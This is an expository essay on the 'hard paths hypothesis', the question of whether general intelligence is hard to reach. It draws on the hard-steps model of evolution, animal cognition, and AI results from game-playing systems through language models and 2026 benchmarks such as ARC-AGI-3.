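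A thought experiment in which large brains have no physical drawbacks isolates the effect of the environment. If easy paths are common, many species should then evolve general intelligence. Ngo expects nearly all species to evolve further narrow skills and most to stop there. Many animals are too solitary for communication to matter much. Others couldn't use complex tools however clever they were, or would soon exploit other animals so well that more intelligence would gain them little. He also takes the absence of even rudimentary languages in other social species as a sign that language isn't worth much to them.

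Ngo claims that elephants wouldn't evolve human intelligence even with extra neurons and extra time. A reader had summed up his argument as the observation that elephants have large brains, live long social lives and can handle objects, but didn't evolve human intelligence. Ngo replied that this observation provides very little information, because if elephants had evolved it, they would now be asking why primates hadn't.

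That makes it a prediction that nobody can test. Ngo himself also notes that other animals are not a random sample of possible environments. Chimpanzees share most of their history with us, so if our ancestors were lucky, theirs were too. The same may hold for much more distant relatives, since sexual selection is very old and might be essential. Or the small storage capacity of DNA might act as regularisation, pushing animals out of narrow solutions because a genome can't hold a separate routine for every situation. Neither would be present in AI training by default. So even if most of the animals did succeed, a developer couldn't conclude that ordinary training environments would work.

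### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Our existence guarantees that everything human intelligence required evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of it evolved again or in another lineage. Cases where it did are therefore less exposed to observation selection effects.

Shulman and Bostrom give echolocation as an example. Suppose you are undecided between two hypotheses, one on which echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers like us and one on which it exists on all of them. Humans didn't need bats to echolocate, so finding it on Earth is ordinary evidence, and it makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. The same reasoning applies to repeated innovations. If an innovation takes $\beta$ years on average, the chance of at least one further occurrence in a period of $\tau$ years is

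$$1 - e^{-\tau/\beta},$$

which goes to zero as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta$ at a trillion years and $\tau$ at a billion, it is about 0.1%. A single repeat therefore rules out extreme difficulty, and biologists think that multicellular life arose more than 40 times.

Complex behaviour has also evolved repeatedly. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had only a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large central nervous systems and good memories, and they make some use of tools. The crow lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and the elephant lineage about 100 million years ago. Betty, a captive crow, bent a straight wire into a hook without any training and used it to pull up a bucket of food.

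This is decent evidence for easy paths as far as crow-level intelligence. The environments of an octopus and a crow have little in common, so flexible learning doesn't seem to need a very particular one. In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three readings that remain open:

- Human-level intelligence is also fairly easy to evolve.
- There is a hard step between the abilities of a crow or a chimpanzee and those of a human.
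- The common ancestor had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend, and we see it only because our existence depended on it.

The third is hard to exclude because all these animals inherited nervous systems. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. The intelligence of octopuses and crows may likewise depend on some equally obscure shared inheritance.

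The second reading matters most for the hard paths hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom compare animal intelligence to a chess program, which beats people at chess but uses methods that don't extend to anything else. A crow's abilities seem much broader, though they may still be impossible to build on. The fact that no other animal has reached a human level isn't clear evidence of a barrier, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have already driven many species to extinction. Most evolved civilisations might therefore find no other species at their level, even if their kind of intelligence were easy to evolve.

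### The hard-steps model

The dates of past evolutionary changes provide another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligent life took to evolve on Earth is similar to the lifetime of the Sun. Intelligent life took more than four billion years to appear, and the Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about one billion more. Evolution and the ageing of stars are unrelated, so there was no reason to expect such similar timescales.

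Carter considered how long intelligence would typically take to evolve if there were no deadline. If it took far less time than a star's lifetime, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it took about as long as a star's lifetime, the match would be a strange coincidence. If it took far longer, most planets would run out of time, and the few that succeeded would mostly do so late. Carter preferred this last explanation and supposed that the path to intelligence included one or more hard steps, whose expected waiting times are longer than the time available. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen within the time allowed.

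The mathematics is short. Let there be $n$ steps that must happen in order, and let step $i$ occur at a constant rate $\lambda_i$ once the previous step is complete. The probability density for waiting times $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t_i}.$$

If the window of habitability has length $T$ and every $\lambda_i T$ is tiny, the exponentials stay close to 1 throughout the window. The density is then practically constant at $\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n$. To get the probability of success, multiply it by the volume of all the combinations of waiting times that add up to $T$ or less:

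$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps by } T) \approx \lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n \, \frac{T^n}{n!}.$$

Because the density is constant, every combination of waiting times that fits into the window is about equally likely, given success. The $n$ waiting times and the time left at the end add up to $T$, and nothing distinguishes one of these $n+1$ stretches from another. Each therefore has the same average length,

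$$\frac{T}{n+1}.$$

The rates determine how many planets succeed, but on a planet that does succeed, a hard step takes the same time on average however hard it is.

If four steps must happen within five billion years, and each would need 500 billion years on average, then $\lambda_i T = 0.01$ and the chance of success is $0.01^4/24$, or about one in 2.4 billion. On the successful planets, each step takes a billion years on average, with a billion years left over. If the third step were a million times harder, the chance of success would drop to one in 2.4 million billion, but on the successful planets that step would still take about a billion years on average.

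*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) argues that life's early appearance on Earth is what we should expect even if the origin of life was one of several hard steps. The early date therefore doesn't show that the origin of life must be easy, as many people had concluded it did. Shulman and Bostrom quote Hanson's illustration, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error and only successes get reported. Even if one lock would normally take a million years, the reported time for it would average 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

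These are averages, and the gaps in a single history can be very uneven. With $n$ steps, the standard deviation of each gap is $\sqrt{n/(n+2)}$ of its mean, which is 82% for four steps.

The time Earth has left as a habitable planet limits the number of hard steps. If there are $n$ hard steps, then among planets that succeed within $T$, the share that succeed by an earlier time $t$ is $(t/T)^n$. With $t = 4.4$ and $T = 5.5$ billion years, that is 21% for seven steps, the figure Shulman and Bostrom give. For 20 steps it is about 1%, and for 100 it is about two in ten billion. Carter at first thought there were one or two hard steps, because he assumed that Earth would remain habitable for much longer. Watson (2008) used the shorter window and estimated four.

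Shulman and Bostrom see some good news for AI in this. The model rules out hundreds of hard steps on the way to intelligence, and it implies that very likely at most one has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps and the last has just happened, the chance that another happened in those six million years is below 1%.

A limit on the number of hard steps doesn't tell us how hard they were, though. The single step that the model allows since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees could be arbitrarily hard, and we couldn't tell from the dates. The limit may also be too strict for recent evolution. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends the model to include disasters that undo earlier steps. If disasters affect complex life more than simple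 life, the steps cluster towards the present, so the growth in complexity over the past 500 million years might include hard steps that researchers have overlooked.

The hard-steps model can't detect another kind of difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first design to appear takes over and usually can't support human-level intelligence. Most planets would then never reach that level, while the few with a lucky design would reach it without unusual delay. In neural network terms, the hard-steps model describes a very long plateau, while Shulman and Bostrom's scenario describes a bad basin. Ngo's worry about models stuck with narrow skills is closer to the bad basin. Shulman and Bostrom concede that engineers could conceivably run into similar dead ends, but think people are better than evolution at starting again with a new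 approach.

### How strong is the evidence for hard steps?

Carter's argument starts from the number of steps and the remaining time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead used the dates of four transitions to estimate how hard each one is: the origin of life, complex (eukaryotic) cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They started by giving equal weight to every power of ten between $10^{-14}$ and $10^{10}$ billion years for each transition's expected time. They then updated on the dates, correcting for the fact that we could only have observed a history that led to intelligent life.

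In the version with three transitions (life, complex cells and intelligence), the starting assumptions gave 27% of the weight to rates at which a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of intelligent life. Updating on the dates cut that to less than 1%. The dates made very fast rates implausible, since a transition that typically takes a million years shouldn't take a billion, but did almost nothing to rule out very slow ones.

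We can use the evidence to distinguish easy steps from hard ones, but not to tell how hard the hard ones are. Estimates of that depend on the starting assumptions. To put even 10% of the weight on rates that give Earth better than a 10% chance of completing the transitions, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had to assume that no transition in a three-step version is expected to take more than about 40 billion years. They consider this limit unrealistically low, though someone who thinks that intelligence evolved by ordinary gradual selection may find it more realistic. They also acknowledge that adopting SIA reverses the result.

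They allow for enormous waiting times because some transitions may resemble parity functions. If a transition needs a specific combination of $N$ yes-or-no elements, and no part of the combination is useful alone, the rate of finding it falls as $2^{-N}$. They suggest that human language might be like this, if it depended on several genetic variants that had no benefit until all were present. But they also mention the opposing view that selection improved language gradually, as it did the eye, in which case there would have been a staircase of useful intermediate steps. Protein folding shows how much a staircase matters. A chain of 300 units has more than $10^{285}$ possible shapes, yet most proteins fold within seconds, because evolution has shaped them so that partial folding leads towards the final form.

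Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are considered improbable mainly because each happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for that. The first lineage to acquire an innovation may have occupied the available niche and kept competitors out, or it may have changed the planet so that the innovation couldn't arise again, as oxygen-producing life destroyed the conditions in which life began.

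Other origins may also have vanished without trace. Plants and algae got their photosynthetic organelles from a bacterium that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that the amoeba *Paulinella* had acquired its own photosynthetic organelles in much the same way about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If this lineage had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

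Mills and colleagues propose that human intelligence evolved late because Earth's environment couldn't support it earlier. Humans need an atmosphere with more than half of today's oxygen, and Earth has reliably had one for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of its history. On their account, intelligence may be a predictable result once a planet has suitable conditions. They call this a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted that model.

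In a blog post replying to the paper, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any of the known transitions might have been delayed until conditions were right, but objects that Mills and colleagues leave the overall pattern unexplained. The gaps between the transitions are roughly equal to one another and to the time that Earth has left, which would be a remarkable coincidence if each transition had depended on a different environmental change. He adds that the universe looks empty, so if nothing up to our present stage was improbable, something very improbable must still lie between us and a civilisation visible from far away.

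The coincidence is less striking than Hanson suggests. Mills and colleagues put the average gap between the five candidates at 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. In a hard-steps model with five steps, the gaps should typically vary by about 0.7 billion years. So the observed spacing is, if anything, more regular than hard steps would normally produce, and this may be because people chose the candidates partly for their even spacing.

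Oxygen doesn't settle the matter either, at least for intelligence. A lack of it explains why humans didn't appear a billion years ago, but land animals had suitable air for some 340 million years before humans appeared. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that intelligence was impossible before vertebrates reached land, which itself required oxygen, faster rates of evolving intelligence became more plausible. Their analysis still gave over 60% of the weight to rates at which intelligence appears on fewer than one planet in a trillion.

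### Why AI training differs from evolution

Most of the candidate hard steps have little to do with AI. A developer doesn't have to produce a living cell or an oxygen-rich atmosphere. If intelligent life is rare because cells are hard to evolve, that is no reason to expect neural networks to be hard to train. And the dates when the steps occurred can't show which steps were hard.

A dispute about life on other planets has the same structure. Charles Lineweaver reviewed the work of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues in *A Lonely Universe*, an essay in the magazine Inference. According to a critical letter in Inference, he seems to accept that humans were unlikely to have arisen on Earth by now. He denies that we can infer much from this about life elsewhere unless it has to go through the same transitions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' answer is that if there were a much easier evolutionary route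 to intelligence, we should expect to have taken it ourselves. This answer doesn't extend to AI, because AI can start with a data centre and a library, which no evolved species could have done.

The biggest difference may be that an AI can learn from text humans have already written. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in reply to Ngo's post that language poses a chicken-and-egg problem for evolution. Speaking is useless unless someone can understand, and there is nothing to understand until someone speaks. Similarly, the mental abilities needed to build a technological society may bring little benefit to anyone who doesn't already live in one. Byrnes suspected that such problems explain why human-like intelligence took so long to evolve. An AI trained on human text doesn't face them, since the language and the technology already exist. He thought GPT-3 had shown that text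 was enough to give a model a wide range of human-like concepts, and that its limitations came from its architecture.

Ngo agreed with the point about language and edited his post to include it, though he still doubted that training on text alone would lead to reasoning. He wrote this in 2020, before developers regularly used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason.

The other large difference is that people design training environments deliberately. Natural selection doesn't aim at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that it often works against it, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. Much of selection also acts on unrelated traits, such as resistance to parasites. An engineer can reward intelligence directly, notice when a search is stuck, and supply a smooth series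 of increasingly hard tests. The experiments with parities and star-shaped graphs show how much the right series can help.

Ngo accepts that designers have these advantages but doubts that they will always know which features to supply. If animals without flexible limbs gain little from general intelligence, an AI may need a simulated world in which it can use tools freely, and he thought that even the best video games were far from providing one. (Software may avoid this problem, since a program that can write and run other programs has very flexible tools without needing limbs.) He also suggested that a model might need thousands or millions of example theories before it learned to reason scientifically in a general way, but humanity has produced far fewer good ones. In his view, anyone confident of having found the right tasks should ask why earlier researchers, who were equally confident,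 were wrong.

We should expect hard steps to be evenly spaced only in histories that are known to have succeeded before a deadline, so forecasts of AI can't assume even spacing. Suppose that AGI requires two more breakthroughs, one that would take 200 years on average and another that would take 2,000. Among the possible futures in which both happen within 20 years, each takes about seven years on average. But only about one future in 2,000 is like that. A forecaster doesn't know that both will happen in time, and should expect them to take 2,200 years in total. For the same reason, a forecaster can't assume that a hard stage will be as quick as an easy one.

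This selection effect also does not apply to the history of AI. People would be here to study that history whether AI systems had become more general or stayed narrow, so both the successes and the failures count as ordinary evidence.

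## From narrow game players to language models

For much of the twentieth century, many people expected a machine would need something like human intelligence to beat the best chess players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but couldn't play any other game. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated one of the strongest Go players in 2016, and its AlphaStar, which reached the top rank of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, were just as narrow.

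Ngo's main empirical argument for the hard paths hypothesis is that researchers keep choosing tasks that seem to require general intelligence, training systems to do them, and discovering that the tasks didn't require it. In 2021, Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, debated how hard it would be to make AI safe. By then, Ngo had added the computer game Dota and protein folding to the list of such tasks. He expected the pattern to last until after AI had surpassed people at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research.

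DeepMind's AlphaZero is perhaps the best example of a general training method producing narrow systems. A single algorithm learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human at all three. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go.

### What five narrow successes can show

Suppose that a share $q$ of demanding tasks would lead training to general ability. The chance that five independent tasks all fail to do so is

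$$(1-q)^5,$$

which is still about 5% when $q$ is 45%. So five narrow successes are good evidence against the idea that nearly every hard task leads to general ability. They are compatible with a world in which a third of them do, and most people would call that easy paths.

The five are not a fair sample either. If some tasks require general ability and others don't, researchers will solve the narrow ones first, so a list of tasks solved by 2020 would be mostly narrow whatever the proportion of narrow tasks overall. Deep Blue arguably doesn't belong among the five, because its engineers wrote most of its chess knowledge by hand, so it provides little evidence about where training leads.

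The games are also closed worlds, which is a bigger problem. The rules of Go fit on a page, and nothing outside the board affects who wins. A system that also understood physics and French would play no better, so in Ngo's terms an AGI has no advantage over a specialist. It is therefore unsurprising that training on Go produced a specialist, and more computing power wouldn't have changed the result. Text is different because people write about nearly everything, so knowing about almost anything helps to predict some of it.

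The results from games therefore suggest only that a single closed task, however difficult, is unlikely to produce general ability. Researchers have also tried three of the special features that Ngo mentioned: competition between agents, realistic simulation and human feedback.

### Hide-and-seek and its successors

Competition is attractive as a training method because improving opponents give each other harder problems, so nobody has to design a curriculum. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a world of movable boxes and ramps. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but neither team was rewarded for using tools. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to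 climb over using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the search began.

Baker and colleagues then tested whether the agents could apply what they had learned to five new tasks in the same simulated world, such as locking boxes in a particular order or building to a plan. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did better than untrained ones on three of the five, and only by modest margins. This is weak transfer, given that the physics and the objects were the same.

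DeepMind tried variety on a much larger scale. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), its Open-Ended Learning Team built a simulated world called XLand that could generate games automatically. The final agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes. On games held back from training, they scored at least sometimes in all but a handful, which were impossible even for people. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team enlarged the set of possible tasks to more than $10^{40}$ and trained an agent called AdA. It could work out the hidden rules of a new task over a few attempts, about as quickly as human players.

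Variety seems to have helped more than competition alone, much as training on more tasks pushed Raventós and colleagues' transformers towards the general strategy. But every new XLand task recombines the same kinds of objects, movements and goals, so although AdA can learn an unfamiliar rule about what happens when two objects touch, it can't read a sentence.

Later researchers applied similar ideas to language models, and the training transferred to more distant tasks. *SPIRAL* (Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to play a simplified form of poker against copies of itself, and reported improvements of 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests. *Absolute Zero* (Andrew Zhao, Yiran Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model invent and solve its own programming puzzles, with a computer checking the answers. The average mathematics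 score of a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way rose by about 15 points.

These models had already read a great deal of mathematics, so training on games may mostly have taught them to use it more reliably, rather than teaching them general reasoning. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give a reason to suspect this in *Spurious Rewards*. They rewarded a related model at random, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 from rewarding correct answers. Other families of models gained little or nothing from random rewards. A fair test of self-play would therefore need several different base models and a comparison with meaningless rewards.

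Simulated worlds have also become much easier to make. DeepMind's Genie 3 generates an interactive world from a written description. In 2025 the company tested an agent called SIMA 2 in such worlds and found that it could follow instructions there. SIMA 2 also did better than its predecessor in two games that it had not trained on, though DeepMind acknowledged that the agent still struggled with long, multi-step tasks. SIMA 2 is built on DeepMind's language model, Gemini, so here too simulation added to what the model had learned from text.

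The same is true of human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes versions of GPT-3 trained on people's judgements of their answers. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The trained models also followed instructions in languages that hardly appeared in the feedback data. That is impressive transfer, though the models presumably knew those languages already and only had to learn that people wanted instructions followed.

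None of the three features has produced broad ability in a network trained from scratch. All three have worked better on a model that had first learned to predict text, and text is an environment that nobody designed to produce intelligence.

### GPT-3

GPT-3 was the first serious counterexample to the induction from games. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained it only to predict text, then gave it new tasks by putting a few worked examples in the prompt (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). It could translate, answer questions and unscramble words with the same parameters, whereas AlphaZero had needed a new network for each board game.

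GPT-3's arithmetic shows the extent and limits of this. It got about 80% of three-digit additions right. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of these problems and found only 17, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating rather than recalling answers. But it solved only about a quarter of four-digit additions and a tenth of five-digit ones, even though the same method works for numbers of any length.

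Shah had considered hard paths one of the main reasons to expect AGI later than many of his colleagues did. After GPT-3, he thought it more likely that designing the environment wouldn't be too hard. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

Byrnes kept the hypothesis. He saw GPT-3's success at language, arguably without being able to reason, as the same type of evidence as Deep Blue's success at chess, though much weaker. In both cases, a system had become very good at a task that people associated with thinking, and the task turned out not to require thinking. Byrnes instead blamed GPT-3's arguable inability to reason on its architecture, and thought that no setting of a transformer's parameters would let it reason.

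Later models count against Byrnes's position more than against Ngo's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol has settled old open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. That is reasoning under all but a very demanding definition, and most leading models are still transformers. Companies publish few details about their models, so Byrnes could reply that the design has changed in ways that matter.

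In 2020 Ngo suggested labelling good and bad reasoning in GPT-3's training text as a way to get closer to AGI. Developers eventually did something similar when they kept text prediction and added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This seems to support the view that the task was the obstacle. But Yue and colleagues found that models trained only on text could already produce valid solutions to hard problems if they had enough attempts, so text may have taught more reasoning than a single attempt showed.

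### Can memorising lead to understanding?

By 2021 Ngo had an explanation for why predicting text might work. Yudkowsky had described GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo answered that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuous spectrum. A model that has to memorise more and more patterns, he argued, must start to represent them abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the result is a gradually improving model of the world. He admitted that he deserved less credit for this view's fit with the evidence because he had adopted it only after seeing the GPT models.

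A little arithmetic shows why it is plausible. Suppose that storing a pattern by itself takes $b$ bits, while a shared rule takes $R$ bits and leaves only $r$ bits to store for each pattern. With $M$ patterns, the rule is the cheaper option when

$$R + Mr < Mb, \qquad \text{or} \qquad M > \frac{R}{b-r}.$$

A complete table of sums for numbers up to 999 has a million entries of about 11 bits each. Instructions for adding column by column would take far less space, and they also work for larger numbers. If a system has limited memory and enough different sums to learn, learning how to add takes less of that memory than memorizing the sums.

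However, this shows only that the general solution is better. Training may still miss it, as it did in Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiments. There also have to be shared rules to find, and Ngo pointed out in 2020 that large networks can memorise random feedback, which has none. Text is favourable on both counts because it is full of regularities, many of them easy to learn.

Yudkowsky accepted that a deeper grasp of patterns could grow out of memorising more of them, but he doubted that systems built like GPT would reach human depth, just as earlier designs had failed to learn patterns that transformers could. He also noted that people reach their level of generality from far fewer patterns.

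### The case for a simple core

Yudkowsky believes that general intelligence has a relatively simple core. Without one, he argues, evolution would have produced a collection of unrelated special-purpose abilities, and people who evolved to hunt and gather could not have walked on the Moon. He thinks training would find this core because questions about how the world works have one set of right answers. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects whatever produced the belief. The easiest method of solving one problem also tends to solve others; for example, an algorithm that can drive a red car can also drive a blue one.

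His colleague Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), describes good thinking as "something like an attractor well". He argues that many training scenarios teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because one simple logical structure underlies them all. He compares this structure to the laws of arithmetic, which hold no matter what someone is adding. In his view, a system trained far enough will slide into the well and start to work in fields far from its training, which he calls the "sharp left turn". The later debate, which *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* reviews, is largely about whether an AI's goals would generalise along with its abilities. The well is the part that matters for the hard paths hypothesis, because it amounts to a claim that general ability has a large basin in many different environments.

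Soares's main evidence is that natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight. This evidence is subject to the observation selection effect, since we would see the same thing even if the well were tiny. He lists several replies he gets, including that culture explains human success, but chooses not to argue against them in detail.

Ngo developed the reply about culture in the 2021 exchange. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, and the two lineages split too recently for a major redesign to be likely. He thinks chimpanzees already have considerable general intelligence, but that evolution never selected for applying it to skills such as building technology, because those skills would not have been useful without an accumulating culture. An AI trained on human text has that culture from the start. Ngo therefore does not expect AI to make the sudden leap that humans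 did, and sees the range of animal minds as a better guide to how generality develops.

Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, said that predicting the world and influencing it may have more in common with each other than living in a chimpanzee troop has with doing science, so an AI might transfer its skills more easily than a chimpanzee could. Carl Shulman suggested that small improvements could have large effects without any new core. A system that makes fewer errors per step can suddenly complete much longer chains of reasoning, as in the 20-step task.

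Game-playing programs are a problem for the idea that general intelligence has a simple core. AlphaZero went far beyond human level at Go without developing general ability. Go does seem too narrow to teach the right lessons, but that means training can reach the core only in some environments, which is where the disagreement with Ngo began. Yudkowsky's point about false beliefs has the same limit. Training corrects only the beliefs that affect the score, and a Go program has no beliefs about chemistry to correct.

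Even so, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that environments would hold AI back. He argued that posing a hard problem usually takes much less effort than solving one, so developers could always make their simulations more challenging. Ngo was less confident. He thought rich artificial environments for open-ended reinforcement learning would be hard to create, and that learning from long-term results in the real world would be very slow.

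Yudkowsky is surely right that problems a model can't solve are easy to supply. But, as with Prakash and Buvanesh's graphs, a developer needs problems that the model can learn from and can't solve by a trick, and those are harder to supply.

### Games nobody has explained

The best-known recent test of whether an AI can learn something unfamiliar is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation. Players get no instructions, so they have to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before the launch, and people can solve every game. ARC-AGI-3 is much closer than Go to testing the generality Ngo had in mind, because the system must learn each game while playing it, without any change to its parameters.

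When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the results again looked like narrow skill. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, every leading model scored below 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on one game with the help of software people had written for it, then scored zero on a game it hadn't seen before.

Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on games that are not public, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes each state of the game to the model and sends its moves back.

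- In the Standard harness, the model decides which notes to write down, and only those notes carry over as the game goes on. ARC Prize uses the same set-up for every company's models.
- The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the record gets too long, the system condenses it. These are features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

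A person playing under the first condition would forget their train of thought after every move and have to rely on a notepad. With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it did. With the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning preserved, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

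The lower number is better for comparing companies, but the higher one is probably more informative about the hard paths hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns what ability training produced, and the parameters were the same in both cases. Preserving a model's reasoning also gives it no hints about the games, unlike the software written for Opus 4.6. The gap still matters because knowing what to write down is itself a general skill, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness.

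Astra also learned quickly. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to keep an advantage, because a machine might need far more exploration. In a separate set-up where it could write code, Astra dealt with a maze game by building a route-finder, adding rules for combat and then for moving guards, and checking its predictions against what happened.

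All this is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the hard paths hypothesis, but there are two reasons for caution. First, each game is a small, closed world with fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Second, developers had months to study the public games. If they trained on many imitations, the result would resemble XLand, where agents learned new games of a familiar type. We can't tell from the score alone whether this happened or the ability transferred from text and programming.

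### How general are the systems of late 2026?

Transfer to something less like a puzzle would be stronger evidence. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it is much better than its predecessor at controlling robots, including on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, ahead of most systems built specifically for robots. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8% and the previous version of Fable 27.6%. People use Fable mostly for programming and office work, so its lead over most specialized robot systems is close to the opposite of the pattern Ngo saw in games.

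This ability also spreads unevenly. Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 but did less than half as well as Fable 5.2 with the robot. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with only 53.9%.

The hard paths hypothesis seemed most plausible for long projects, and models have made progress on those too. Anthropic describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies or helpers for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder. Operating systems are an unusually convenient case, though, because many examples exist, the work divides into parts, and a test can show whether each part runs.

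The writer Ethan Mollick tried the model on less convenient jobs in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing). He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with lights into a games console, for which he knew of no public instructions, and it worked out the controls from other software and wrote six games. Told to launch a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sellers that draws on the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, which leaves out physical work and dealing with people. Even by that standard, he finds that the model falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

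These systems are not narrow in the way AlphaZero was, but it is hard to tell how much of their breadth comes from transfer and how much from practice. "Never explicitly trained" is a company's description of data that outsiders can't inspect, and developers now train their models on many purpose-built tasks as well as on text.

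## What the demand for purpose-built training environments shows

When Ngo published his post in July 2020, few researchers complained that they had nothing to train on. The reader who objected that environments were not the bottleneck had examples besides Go and GPT-3. Agents did badly at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, but more Atari games wouldn't have helped them. OpenAI's Universe, a huge collection of games and web tasks, had failed despite its size. GPT-3's training run had ended before using all of its text once. The reader doubted that researchers would ever have enough processors for inventing harder tasks to become their main problem.

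Ngo thought this missed the point, because researchers may have all the Atari games they can use and still be training on the wrong things. His test was therefore whether people with 10,000 times the computing power would know what to train on.

By 2026, the complaint that the reader thought unlikely had become common. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI. They conclude that creating tasks and environments for reinforcement learning has become a key bottleneck, and that without good ones, companies risk wasting much of the computing power they add.

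The demand for purpose-built environments may support Ngo less than it appears to. A company can be short of them because it doesn't know what to train on, or because it knows but has trouble building enough environments. The hard paths hypothesis predicts the first kind of shortage, which is the situation Ngo's test describes, but most public information about the market points to the second.

### What AI companies are buying

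An RL environment consists of the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. A task adds a prompt and a grader to an environment. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the environment is an imitation of Excel, the prompt asks for a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. In another, the environment is a software project with a bug, and the grader runs the project's tests. One imitation spreadsheet can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one.

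Companies mainly use purpose-built training environments for reinforcement learning. They also collect successful attempts and train models to imitate them, which is practical when a good solution is easy to produce but a reliable grader isn't.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 start-ups that sell training environments. Most have fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. They report that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites. Older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor provide the doctors, lawyers and bankers who write tasks and grading criteria. AI companies also build environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret.

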